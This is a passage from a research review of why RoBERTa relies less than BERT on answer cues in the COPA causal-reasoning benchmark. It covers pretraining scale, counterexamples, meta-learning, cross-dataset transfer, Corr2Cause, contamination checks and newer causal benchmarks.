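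Greater knowledge could reduce what a model learns about cues in the first place. If the right answer leads the wrong one by a margin m, the training loss for that question is log(1 + exp(−m)), and the question's influence on the model's parameters is proportional to

1 / (1 + exp(m))

This is 0.5 when m = 0 and about 0.05 when m = 3. So a question the model already answers confidently has about a tenth as much influence as one it is undecided on, and does little to reinforce any cue in the answer.

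COPA provides some direct support for this explanation. RoBERTa answered 80% of the questions correctly without any COPA training, while using BERT's next-sentence score to choose answers gave 65%. However, the two methods differ, and fine-tuning starts with a new output layer that can't yet use what the network learned in pretraining.

The pretraining text could also have contained the test questions. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) separates memorisation from reliance on shortcuts by using newly written questions that could not have been in its models' training data. New COPA-style questions would allow the same check on RoBERTa.

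The last possible explanation is that RoBERTa used undetected cues, but it is unlikely to have found them in the answers alone. The answer-only model that defined the Easy subset was also a RoBERTa, so the subset should expose RoBERTa's cues at least as well as BERT's. The test could still have missed associations between premise and answer. But association alone can't explain why RoBERTa also did much better than BERT when Han and Wang offered both a cause and an effect of the same event.

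### How much text it takes

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of more pretraining text while keeping nearly everything else the same. They pretrained 12 RoBERTa-type models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the published RoBERTa-base, which they estimated had trained on about 30 billion words.

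They then fine-tuned the models on 20 tasks in which two rules fitted the training labels equally well. One rule used a surface feature, such as whether a sentence contains "the", and the other used a linguistic feature, such as whether its main verb ends in "-ing". "Cats who eat mice are purring" satisfies the verb rule, but "Cats who are eating mice purr" does not, because "eating" isn't the main verb. Each task paired one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features.

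The linguistic rule and the surface rule gave opposite answers on the test sentences. The researchers scored each model by the correlation between its answers and the linguistic rule. A score of 1 means the model always followed the linguistic rule, and −1 means it always followed the surface rule. The researchers also used control tasks to check that a model could learn each feature on its own.

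Most models passed these controls, even those with little pretraining, but nearly all preferred the surface rule when both rules predicted the labels. Only RoBERTa-base preferred the linguistic rule fairly consistently, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time. Its choice of rule also depended on the surface feature. It usually ignored the word "the" even when that word perfectly predicted the label, but it tended to follow capitalisation.

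Warstadt and colleagues also replaced a small share of the training sentences with ones that fitted the linguistic rule but not the cue. The table shows how many of these sentences it took for models to begin following the rule instead of the cue.

| Words of pretraining text | Share of contradicting examples at which the preference changed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 million | Change not complete even at 1% |
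| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already changing at 0% |

BERT was pretrained on 3.3 billion words, which falls between the last two rows, in the range where the preference begins to change without help. RoBERTa's larger pretraining collection could therefore explain why it relied less on cues. But the models differed in more than the amount of text. The published RoBERTa-base was also trained on news and web text that the other models lacked, and some of the models trained on less text were smaller.

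The results apply to COPA only by analogy, because deciding whether a main verb ends in "-ing" requires no knowledge of causes. Warstadt and colleagues expect that models need more text to learn to prefer features that involve knowledge of the world. They released their models, so other researchers could fine-tune them on COPA, although those with the least pretraining might have learned too little to beat guessing.

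### Training examples that contradict the cue

Pretrained models need only a few examples that contradict a cue to rely on it less, but they do seem to need some. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied this in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, using natural language inference and paraphrase identification. In the inference dataset MNLI, a hypothesis that shares all its words with the premise usually follows from it. The HANS test contains cases where it doesn't. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" doesn't imply that the manager saw the tourists.

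They also trained the models on QQP, a set of question pairs in which questions with the same words usually mean the same thing. They then tested the models on PAWS, which contains pairs with the same words but different meanings.

| Model | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | PAWS (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 40.1 |
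| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 39.5 |

Pretraining helped a great deal on HANS, where guessing gives 50%, and RoBERTa did better than BERT. On PAWS it hardly helped at all.

MNLI has 393,000 training examples, and in 727 of them the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but doesn't follow from it. To see whether such examples mattered, Tu and colleagues removed examples whose hypothesis didn't follow from the premise, starting with those where the two shared the most words. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples did not have this effect. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the other models.

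However, 6.4% is about 25,000 examples, far more than the 727 strict counterexamples. Their experiments with multi-task training, in which a model learns from several datasets at once, are better evidence that a few examples can matter. Multi-task training raised BERT-base from 36.1% to 45.9% on PAWS and RoBERTa-base from 42.6% to 51.7%. When the researchers removed 228 counterexamples from QQP's 364,000 training pairs, BERT fell to 38.2%, whereas removing 228 random pairs left it at 44.3%. The additional datasets had mainly helped BERT learn from the few counterexamples already in QQP.

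On HANS, multi-task training raised BERT-base to 68.2% but didn't help RoBERTa-base. RoBERTa may already have been getting what it could from MNLI's counterexamples.

Longer fine-tuning helped as well. BERT's accuracy on ordinary questions levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth. A researcher who chooses the final model by its score on ordinary questions may therefore stop too early. The final models in the COPA experiments were chosen this way, from up to ten passes of training, so they may have relied on cues more than necessary.

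Counterexamples are rare in MNLI but make up a much larger share of COPA, where even the most widespread cue, the word "a", often points to the wrong answer. This would help explain why COPA's cues didn't decide most of BERT's or RoBERTa's answers. Both models trained on the same questions, so it would explain the difference between them only if RoBERTa learned more from each counterexample.

### Stronger pretraining does not defeat every cue

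*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) compared BERT-base and RoBERTa-base by removing cues from individual examples. A language model proposed surface patterns, and statistical tests identified which ones predicted a label. Another language model then rewrote examples to remove one of these patterns without changing the right answer. If this lowered the classifier's confidence in the label linked to the pattern, the researchers concluded that the classifier had used the pattern.

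Of ten patterns in MNLI, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. The three that only BERT used were all associated with contradiction. The tenth pattern strongly predicted contradiction in the data, but neither model used it. In a check of 100 rewritten examples, 94 still had the right label, as intended.

The order reversed on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that models classify as toxic or not. BERT scored 59.0% on its worst combination of demographic group and label, and RoBERTa scored 55.7% on its worst. Both models used all ten patterns there, including mentions of particular demographic groups. Ravuru and Srivastava write that stronger pretraining stops models from relying on cues based on shared words, but does not stop them from linking identity with toxicity.

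The six patterns that RoBERTa used in MNLI must include all three that involve shared words, yet it still scored much higher than BERT on HANS. RoBERTa apparently used shared words as a cue but could override it more often than BERT could. The same may be true on COPA.

Larger models also learn accidental patterns. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined the Tülu 3 language models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and were fine-tuned on the same data. All three learned patterns such as leaving out an introductory sentence when a request contained the phrase "Write a Python function". The smallest model followed the patterns most consistently, but size made no great difference. RoBERTa-large is hardly bigger than BERT-large, so size could not explain the difference between those two.

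### Ease of extraction and strength of evidence

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) argue in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that whether a model uses a cue or the intended feature depends on how easily it can extract each from its pretrained representation, and on how much evidence against the cue the training data contains. Their account covers many of the results above.

The motivating case is MNLI, where 90% of the training examples whose two sentences share words are labelled "entailment". BERT tends to conclude that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", even though who did what to whom can be recovered from its internal vectors with over 90% accuracy. The puzzle is why BERT uses the weaker feature, shared words, instead.

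A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a cue points to the right label in 90 of 100 training examples. The intended feature always determines the label, but at some stage of training the network reads that feature correctly in only a share q of cases. If the two kinds of error are independent, the best way to combine the signals is to give each one the weight

log( p / (1 − p) )

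where p is how often it points to the right label.

| How often the network reads the intended feature correctly (%) | Weight of that reading | Weight of the cue | Expected right answers among the 10 counterexamples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 0 |
| 95 | 2.94 | 2.20 | 9.5 |

If the network reads the intended feature with 80% accuracy, it does best by following the cue whenever the two disagree. It then gets 90 of the 100 examples right, compared with 80 if it followed its reading of the intended feature, but it gets every counterexample wrong. At 95% accuracy, it does best by following the intended feature. More counterexamples have a similar effect. If the cue held in only 75% of cases, its weight would fall to 1.10, and the network would do best by following the intended feature even at 80% accuracy.

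Lovering and colleagues measured ease of extraction by minimum description length, or MDL. They trained a classifier to detect a feature from growing amounts of data and added up how poorly it predicted each new batch:

MDL = −Σᵢ log₂ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, earlier batches)

Here yᵢ indicates whether sentence xᵢ contains the feature. A feature that the classifier learns quickly and accurately has a low MDL. The MDL of the cue divided by that of the intended feature therefore measures how easy the intended feature is to extract relative to the cue.

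Researchers trained models on 20 artificial grammar datasets, each with an intended rule and a cue, such as the presence of a particular word. For each dataset, they found the smallest share of counterexamples to the cue that led a model to follow the rule almost perfectly. The easier the rule was to extract relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation between relative ease of extraction and the share of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT and −0.74 for RoBERTa. When the rule was easier to extract than the cue, models could learn it without any counterexamples.

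These are correlations, and Lovering and colleagues note that they did not show that ease of extraction causes the choice. RoBERTa also performed about as well as BERT on their tasks. Their experiments therefore support a mechanism that could make RoBERTa less dependent on COPA's cues, but don't show a general difference between the two models.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how this might work on COPA. Using the answers alone gave 59.6% accuracy, which corresponds to a weight of 0.39 for the cues. After balanced training, the classifiers on the frozen networks scored 70.5% for BERT and 76.7% for RoBERTa, which correspond to premise weights of 0.87 and 1.19. On average, the premise should outweigh the cues for both models, by a wider margin for RoBERTa. Individual questions vary around these averages, and the cues would decide an answer mainly when the model got little information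 from the premise.

Studies of other networks found similar results. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that networks sometimes use an easy feature even when a harder one predicts the label better. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that classifiers relied equally on easy and hard features when both were weak predictors, and favoured the easy one more as both became stronger. COPA's individual cues are weak predictors, which may have limited how much models relied on them.

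*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) trained image classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs when the animals' colour also predicted the label. A network without pretraining relied more on colour, while a pretrained one relied more on the animal. But the pretraining images had included cats and dogs, so the pretrained network had already learned something very close to the task.

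Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, derived how this can happen in very simple networks. Among all the solutions that fit the fine-tuning data, training selects the one with the lowest total penalty on its feature weights. For a small weight z, the penalty is approximately

z² / (2√k)

where k is usually larger for features that were important in pretraining. A feature with a k that is 100 times larger costs a tenth as much to use. Whether pretraining has this influence also depends on the size of the network's initial weights, and in some settings it has none. BERT and RoBERTa are far more complicated than these networks, so the theory is at most a guide to what may have happened in them.

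### Meta-learning with 100 balanced questions

In *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons*, Kavumba and colleagues tried to change how a model learns from COPA. They describe reliance on cues as a failure to learn and not as a defect of the dataset. Their method is a form of meta-learning, which adjusts a model so that further training will have better results. It used 450 ordinary COPA questions and 100 balanced ones, and repeated these steps:

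1. Draw a small batch of balanced questions and set it aside.
2. Starting from the current parameters θ, take k ordinary training steps on batches of COPA questions. This gives temporary parameters θₖ.
3. Test the temporary model on the balanced batch and calculate its loss L.
4. Change the original parameters in the direction that would reduce this loss:

θ ← θ − β · ∇L(θₖ)

β sets the size of the change. A cue that the model learns in step 2 doesn't help it in step 3, so step 4 favours parameters from which ordinary training teaches the model something more useful than the cue.

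The table compares this with ordinary training, training on all 1,000 balanced questions, and adversarial training, which penalises a model for using answer-only cues.

| Model and training | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Overall (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-large, ordinary | 90.5 | 83.9 | 86.4 |
| RoBERTa-large, adversarial | 70.0 | 56.5 | 61.6 |
| RoBERTa-large, balanced | 90.0 | 88.1 | 88.8 |
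| RoBERTa-large, meta-learning | 92.6 | 89.7 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa-base, ordinary | 80.0 | 71.3 | 74.6 |
| RoBERTa-base, adversarial | 76.3 | 57.0 | 64.4 |
| RoBERTa-base, balanced | 78.4 | 78.1 | 78.2 |
| RoBERTa-base, meta-learning | 87.9 | 78.4 | 82.0 |

Meta-learning gave BERT and RoBERTa their best scores on both COPA subsets, which is direct evidence that a different training procedure can improve the same pretrained model's performance. Adversarial training gave poor scores in every case, so penalising cues was not enough on its own.

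It is less clear whether meta-learning reduced reliance on cues. RoBERTa-large's gap between Easy and Hard questions fell from 6.6 to 2.9 points, but RoBERTa-base's grew slightly, from 8.7 to 9.5. Compared with balanced training, meta-learning improved RoBERTa-base by 9.5 points on Easy questions but only 0.3 on Hard. The smaller model may have kept using the cues while also getting better at the task.

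It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the meta-learning itself. As the algorithm is written, the ordinary training steps are temporary, and every lasting change comes from the loss on balanced questions. The paper doesn't compare this method with training RoBERTa in the usual way on the same 450 ordinary and 100 balanced questions.

For Commonsense Explanation, where models choose the reason a statement makes no sense, the researchers used 288 existing Hard questions and 288 Easy ones for step 1 instead of writing new ones. On the Hard subset, RoBERTa-large rose from 79.1% to 87.1% and RoBERTa-base from 62.1% to 78.6%. On the Easy subset, RoBERTa-large rose from 98.0% to 98.9% and RoBERTa-base from 95.0% to 97.6%. The main text defines Hard questions only for the test set, so these gains are meaningful only if the 288 Hard questions used in step 1 came from outside that set.

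Reliance on cues is only partly a failure to learn. Ordinary COPA questions contain no evidence that a preference for "a" is illegitimate, and the preference helps on questions written by the same people. The 100 balanced questions provide that evidence. Meta-learning reduced the number of balanced questions needed but still depended on data in which the cue fails.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) aims to remove that dependence. It starts from the same problem, that fine-tuning cannot separate the factors that make a task learnable from those that merely accompany it in the data. Its method, GRASP, looks for the accidental factor without labels and blocks parameter changes that would build new reliance on it, while preserving any legitimate use the model already made of it. The paper reports less bias on three datasets without a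 loss in task performance, but it does not address COPA.

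## Whether the ability carries over to other causal questions

The same people wrote COPA's training and test questions, so any wording habit that gives away answers in one set probably does so in the other. Such habits should help little on questions by other writers, where a real skill should still help. RoBERTa partly passes this test. After training on one commonsense dataset, it usually scores well above chance on others, but by only about half its usual margin. The main transfer experiments didn't include COPA or BERT, so they are only indirect evidence about the 2019 gains.

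### What transfer can separate

A model could do well on COPA by learning how everyday causes and effects are related or by learning only the wording of COPA's right answers, so another COPA score can't show which it learned. On a new set of causal questions, a model that had learned only the wording should do no better than guessing, while one that had learned the causal relations should do nearly as well as a model trained on the new set.

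Transfer is less useful for distinguishing knowledge of causes from knowledge of associations. Knowing which events go together helps on any dataset whose wrong answers are mostly unrelated to the premise, no matter who wrote them. Distinguishing the two kinds of knowledge requires questions like those in BCOPA-CE, where the answer choices are a cause and an effect of the same event.

A model can also score well on a new dataset without using causal reasoning learned in fine-tuning. Datasets sometimes share cues, as the argument test and Commonsense Explanation did with the word "not". The score may also come from pretraining. RoBERTa answered 80% of COPA's questions correctly with no COPA training, so if it scored 80% after training on another dataset, that training would not have improved its score. To measure what carries over from fine-tuning, researchers therefore need the same model's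 score without that fine-tuning.

A poor transfer score is harder to interpret, because datasets differ in format as well as content. In COPA, models receive the supposed cause first and the effect second. In PIQA, carrying out the solution brings about the goal, so if researchers put the goal first, a model that had learned COPA's ordering perfectly would treat the goal as the cause. Datasets also differ in the length of their texts, the number of options and the facts they require. A model could have learned something general and still fail for any of these reasons.

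### RoBERTa on five commonsense tests

Kejriwal and Shen (2020), in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, trained a separate version of a RoBERTa-based system on each of five multiple-choice datasets and tested each version on all five. The datasets were HellaSwag, PIQA, aNLI, Social IQA and CycIC. Of these, aNLI is the most similar to COPA, because the system must choose which of two hypotheses better explains two observations. Social IQA contains questions about people's actions and their social consequences, and CycIC covers general knowledge with some logic.

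They measured how much accuracy a model lost when it had trained on a different dataset:

loss = (A_in − A_out) / A_in

Here A_in is the accuracy on a test after training on the same dataset, and A_out is the accuracy on that test after training on a different dataset. The losses ranged from 7% to 57%, and all were statistically significant.

This measure depends on the number of options. A model that fell all the way to guessing would lose only 34% on PIQA, which has two options, but 75% on CycIC, which usually has five. Subtracting the score for guessing, g, makes the tests easier to compare:

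share kept = (A_out − g) / (A_in − g)

The last column of the table averages this share over the four models that had trained on other datasets.

| Test | Guessing (%) | Trained on the same dataset (%) | Trained on another dataset (%) | Share of the gain over guessing kept (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| aNLI | 50 | 81.9 | 62.8 to 68.8 | 53 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 83.5 | 49.0 to 61.1 | 54 |
| PIQA | 50 | 75.6 | 62.8 to 70.2 | 70 |
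| Social IQA | 33 | 76.9 | 49.3 to 53.1 | 41 |
| CycIC | 20 | 81.1 | 35.1 to 50.8 | 36 |

Every model beat guessing on every test, so none had learned only the quirks of its own dataset. Kejriwal and Shen concluded that dataset bias is the most plausible explanation for the drops in score, after ruling out alternatives. For example, the number of options can't explain everything, because scores dropped more on Social IQA, which has three options, than on HellaSwag, which has four. This is still true after subtracting the score expected from guessing.

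However, they didn't rule out differences in format or subject matter. Training on Social IQA teaches a model about embarrassment and gratitude, which is legitimate knowledge that a model can't get from PIQA. CycIC had by far the fewest training examples (6,570, compared with 16,113 to 169,654 for the others), and the model trained on it had the lowest transfer score on each of the other four tests. So it would be wrong to treat the missing half of the gain as the part due to artefacts.

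The half that remained may owe little to fine-tuning. The four models trained on other datasets were all correct on 762 of PIQA's 1,838 questions and all wrong on 180. If their errors had been independent, we would expect about 390 and 20. Some questions are easier than others, which could explain part of the overlap, but the models also shared their pretraining, which probably supplied much of what they knew about PIQA's questions. Scores for RoBERTa without fine-tuning would have helped to settle this, but Kejriwal and Shen did not report them.

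### Transfer to and from CommonsenseQA

Branco and colleagues ran a similar experiment with RoBERTa-large on the four tests they had used to look for shortcuts. Each row is a training dataset, and each column is a test.

| Trained on | Arguments (%) | ARC (%) | PIQA (%) | CommonsenseQA (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced arguments | 83.1 | 31.0 | 57.1 | 29.3 |
| ARC | 58.9 | 43.5 | 62.7 | 34.3 |
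| PIQA | 59.7 | 23.0 | 79.5 | 55.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 62.7 | 38.4 | 68.7 | 73.8 |
| Guessing | 50 | 25 | 50 | 20 |

Training on CommonsenseQA prepared models best for the other tests. A model trained on it kept 72% of the gain over guessing on ARC, 63% on PIQA and 38% on the argument test. Branco and colleagues think this suggests CommonsenseQA has fewer artefacts, which fits their finding that its answers alone are almost useless to a model. But they note that it covers a wide range of everyday knowledge, and this breadth could explain the good transfer by itself.

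The only score below chance was 23.0%, from the model trained on PIQA and tested on ARC, where guessing gives 25%. The two-point gap could easily be luck, so the result means that nothing useful carried over from PIQA to school science, not that training on PIQA was harmful.

The same model got 55.2% on CommonsenseQA, the best result for any model trained on another dataset. This is surprising if PIQA mainly teaches artefacts, as the high score without its goals might suggest. Cues in CommonsenseQA's answers are too weak to explain 55.2%, so the model must have related the answers to the questions. It could have done this by association, and could have learned to do so in pretraining, but training on a dataset with serious artefacts evidently doesn't prevent a model from using what it knows on other datasets.

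Transfer to COPA itself is also hard to interpret. Extra training on GLUCOSE raised the COPA score of Hosseini and colleagues' RoBERTa by almost 12 points, but only to about the level that other laboratories reached with COPA training alone. The extra training may mostly have corrected a version of RoBERTa that had trained badly.

### Renamed variables and reworded claims

A stricter check keeps the task the same and changes only details that shouldn't matter. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies this check using Corr2Cause, a dataset of about 208,000 problems in formal causal inference. Each problem lists the correlations among two to six variables with names like A and B, and the model must decide whether a given causal claim follows from them.

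Suppose A correlates with B, B correlates with C, and A is independent of C, with no hidden variables. Then A and C must both cause B, because if B caused either of them, A and C would be correlated. So the claim that A directly causes B is valid.

Now suppose that A and C do correlate, but become independent once B is known. Three arrangements fit these facts:

- A causes B, which causes C.
- C causes B, which causes A.
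- B causes both A and C.

The claim that A causes B is true only in the first arrangement, so it doesn't follow from the correlations. A program that computed every arrangement compatible with the correlations would answer every problem correctly, whatever the variables' names.

Only about 15% of the claims in the test are valid, so a program that always answered "invalid" would be right 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score:

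F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's "valid" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of valid claims that it finds). Answering at random scores 20.4, but always answering "valid" scores 26.4, which makes it a better baseline. GPT-4 scored 29.1 without training on the task.

After fine-tuning on the dataset, BERT and RoBERTa did very well on the original test. The researchers then tested the same models on two changed versions of it, one with the causal claim reworded and one with the alphabet reversed, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X. Some of the models had trained on MNLI, the natural language inference dataset, before this fine-tuning.

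| Model | Original (F1) | Claim reworded (F1) | Variables renamed (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | 85.3 | 63.6 | 38.5 |
| BERT-large, MNLI first | 90.2 | 67.2 | 52.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 65.1 | 60.2 |
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI first | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |

Rewording the claims or changing the names does not affect the right answers, so these losses are strong evidence that the models had not learned a general method. The best model on the original test lost 39 points when the claims were reworded. But the scores after each change are still well above 26.4, so the models had learned something that still worked. Judging by the test with changed names, RoBERTa had learned more of it than BERT.

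The way the researchers generated the data may partly explain the effect of renaming. They allowed causal arrows to run only from a variable earlier in the list to a later one. If the letters followed that order, no valid claim would have B causing A, and a model could reject every such claim without using the correlations. Reversing the alphabet would then make it reject true claims. RoBERTa's errors fit this explanation. After renaming, the version first trained on MNLI identified only 18% or 30% of the valid claims of indirect causation, depending on the wording, though 83% to 91% of its "valid" answers were correct.

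Results on Corr2Cause are a poor guide to COPA, however. Corr2Cause requires no knowledge of everyday events, so pretraining gives a model little to start from and fine-tuning has to teach almost everything. COPA does require that knowledge, and a model gets most of it from pretraining, which leaves little for fine-tuning to teach. A model trained on 206,000 Corr2Cause examples can still depend on variable names, but this does not show that RoBERTa's knowledge of everyday events is equally fragile.

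Later models solve these problems much better, even without training on the dataset. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) gave two reasoning models the steps of a standard algorithm for recovering causes from correlations. With all the steps in one prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66.3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.6. With a separate prompt for each stage, they scored 83.8 and 79.8. Because the prompts supplied the method, these scores measure how well the models carry out a causal procedure, not whether they would have come up with it themselves.

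### COPA against newly written questions

*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* provides the closest comparison for everyday causes. It tested four models on COPA and on new questions made from news articles published between January and April 2024, after the models' training data ended. GPT-3.5 wrote the questions in an easier and a harder version, and the harder version included invented cause-and-effect pairs as wrong answers. The table also includes e-CARE, a crowdsourced set of causal questions from 2022.

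| Model | COPA (%) | e-CARE (%) | New, easier (%) | New, harder (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 75.2 | 68.4 | 61.6 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 93.7 | 77.8 | 71.5 | 65.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.8 | 81.4 | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.1 | 86.1 | 75.8 | 69.2 |

Claude 3 Opus matched people on COPA but scored 30 points lower on the harder new questions. The paper attributes such drops mainly to the material being new, and concludes that language models retrieve causal knowledge from their training text but cannot derive new knowledge.

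Novelty is only one possible cause of the drop. COPA's creators replaced questions that people disagreed on, while the harder new questions included wrong answers designed to mislead. Some of the new questions were also faulty. Volunteers answered a sample of 260, with three volunteers per question, and the majority chose the official answer on 89% of them. Claude 3 Opus still scored only 73.3% on those where the majority chose the official answer, so faulty questions explain little of the difficulty.

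The scores don't fall steadily as the questions get newer, either. The researchers also used CausalNet, a set of questions that ChatGPT wrote after people had written e-CARE. Three of the four models did better on CausalNet than on e-CARE, and Claude 3 Opus got 93.3%. The difficulty of the questions evidently matters as well as their novelty.

### Test questions in the training text

A more specific worry is that models had seen COPA's questions during pretraining and remembered the answers. COPA has been public since 2011, so later models trained on much of the web could well have seen it. To look for signs of this, *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* used a method called Min-K% Prob, which checks how surprising a model finds the least expected words of a text:

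Min-K%(x) = average of log p(xᵢ | earlier words), over the k% least probable words

According to *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the method, text that a model has already seen should contain fewer very improbable words, so the average log probability of its least probable words should be closer to zero. For Llama 3's least probable tenth of words, this average was 16.6 on COPA and 9.7 on the harder new questions, with the minus sign removed. By this measure, COPA looks less familiar to the model than the new questions do.

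*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* drew the opposite conclusion from this comparison because it treated smaller numbers as a sign of fresher text. Its figures therefore provide no evidence that Llama 3 had memorised COPA. They are only weak evidence that it had not, since GPT-3.5 wrote the new questions, and one language model may easily predict another's prose. COPA's sentences are also very short, which gives a model little context for predicting the next word.

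Memorisation is a smaller concern for BERT and RoBERTa. BERT was trained only on books and Wikipedia. RoBERTa was also trained on web text, but Branco and colleagues found few traces of the tests they examined in similar collections. About 1% of ARC's test questions and 5% of CommonsenseQA's shared a run of words with those texts. RoBERTa answered 71.4% of the overlapping ARC questions correctly, far above its usual score, but that appears to be 10 questions out of 14. On CommonsenseQA, it did slightly worse on the overlapping questions than on the rest.

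They didn't search for COPA, but RoBERTa answered 81.7% of the original and mirrored questions correctly. This is evidence against memorisation, because remembered answers would be wrong on the mirrored copies. RoBERTa also can't have memorised the mirrored questions themselves, because its pretraining ended before anyone had written them.

### Newer causal benchmarks and current models

Because COPA no longer separates good models, researchers have written harder tests of everyday causes. In *Com²*, Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025) used a language model to build chains of events and write questions about their long-term outcomes. GPT-4o scored 80.6% when a chain ran its normal course, but 32.2% when a sudden event changed its direction. None of the 16 models tested scored above 34% on these sudden-event questions.

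People averaged 90 to 92% on *Com²*, but unlike the models, they could see the causal diagrams the questions came from. The official answer is also whichever outcome a language model had proposed as most likely, so part of the gap between people and models may reflect outcomes that are hard for anyone to guess. The models tested are also old now.

*CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) contains 15,000 questions that require an explanation instead of offering choices. In one, the model must explain why a particular person couldn't have voted for a South Korean president, and an accepted answer is that she was born more than two decades after he took office. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 often failed on such questions. Wrong answers don't necessarily show a failure to reason about causes, because a model may not know a fact it needs, such as a birth date.

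*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), a set of 100 short trick questions, shows clear progress between generations of models. One question asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. The distance is short enough to walk, but the car has to get there too. GPT-4o answered 39.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 74.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, both with extended reasoning. Tang did not test people, and only some of the questions are about causes. Still, GPT-4o's failures were a poor guide to what language models could do two years later.

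The strongest results come from a test of causal analysis. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates a new causal system, story and table of data for every problem, so a model can't have memorised the answers. The models can write and run code. In one problem, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. How easily water passes through the soil affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it, so simply comparing irrigated fields with others would mix up the effects of irrigation and soil.

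The problems cover predictions, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened if something had been different. Some cannot be answered from the data, and the only correct response to these is to decline to answer. The table shows results on the questions for which Leban and colleagues marked answers as either right or wrong.

| Model | Correct, average of three runs (%) | Correct in all three runs (%) |
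| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1 | 94.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7 | 67.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5 | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6 | 61.8 |

GPT-6 Astra answered 32 of the 34 core questions correctly in every run, and the other two at least once each. With so few questions, the differences among the middle models mean little, but GPT-6 Astra's lead over them is about five questions. Claude Fable 5.1's score understates its ability because its provider's safety filters blocked some of the tasks.

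Given these results, it is out of date to claim that language models can only retrieve causal knowledge they have read. The variables have realistic names, which could let a model guess some relationships, but scores stayed stable when the researchers changed the stories and names and kept the underlying systems the same. Unlike COPA, *CausalDS* directly tests whether a model can predict the effect of an intervention, and the best model now nearly always succeeds.

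### What this implies for BERT and RoBERTa

BERT and RoBERTa were trained to predict words, which doesn't by itself rule out that either learned something about causes. The newer models also began by learning to predict text, and some of them can now work out the effects of interventions in systems they have never seen. In 2019, it was still reasonable to suspect that a network trained this way could learn only which words go together.

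GPT-6 Astra's success is no evidence that BERT and RoBERTa learned causal reasoning. Newer models are far larger, have been further trained to follow instructions and solve problems, and can reason in many steps before answering. BERT and RoBERTa had none of these advantages and scored each COPA answer in a single pass. RoBERTa could have reached 88% by a very different method from the one a current model uses on the same questions.

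Likewise, failure on other causal questions doesn't show that a model exploited artefacts in a benchmark. GPT-4o's recommendation to walk to the rental agency, for example, doesn't show that RoBERTa did so on COPA. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* argues that predicting each word from the ones before it leads models to confuse the order of a text with the order of causes. BERT and RoBERTa learned by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, so this argument doesn't directly apply to them.

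Claude 3 Opus's 30-point drop shows that a model can score almost perfectly on COPA and still make many mistakes on other causal questions. RoBERTa's 88% on COPA is therefore even weaker evidence that it can answer such questions.

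## What would count as having learned the task

Researchers have proposed or implied at least six conditions for saying that a model has learned COPA. The model should use the whole question, change its answer when a small edit changes the truth, keep its answer when only the wording changes, tell causes from effects, succeed on new questions, and reach its answers by a suitable internal process. A model can meet any one condition without having learned the task, so a convincing case needs several. People also disagree about whether right answers are enough, and whether COPA could show causal reasoning at all.

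### One question, six tests

In the ladder question, a man loses his balance on a ladder, and the model must choose whether he fell off or climbed up as a result. The table shows the question adapted to each condition.

| Condition | Change to the ladder question | What a model should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses the whole question | Remove the premise | Lose its strong preference for falling |
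| Notices small edits | "The man *regained* his balance on the ladder" | Switch to climbing |
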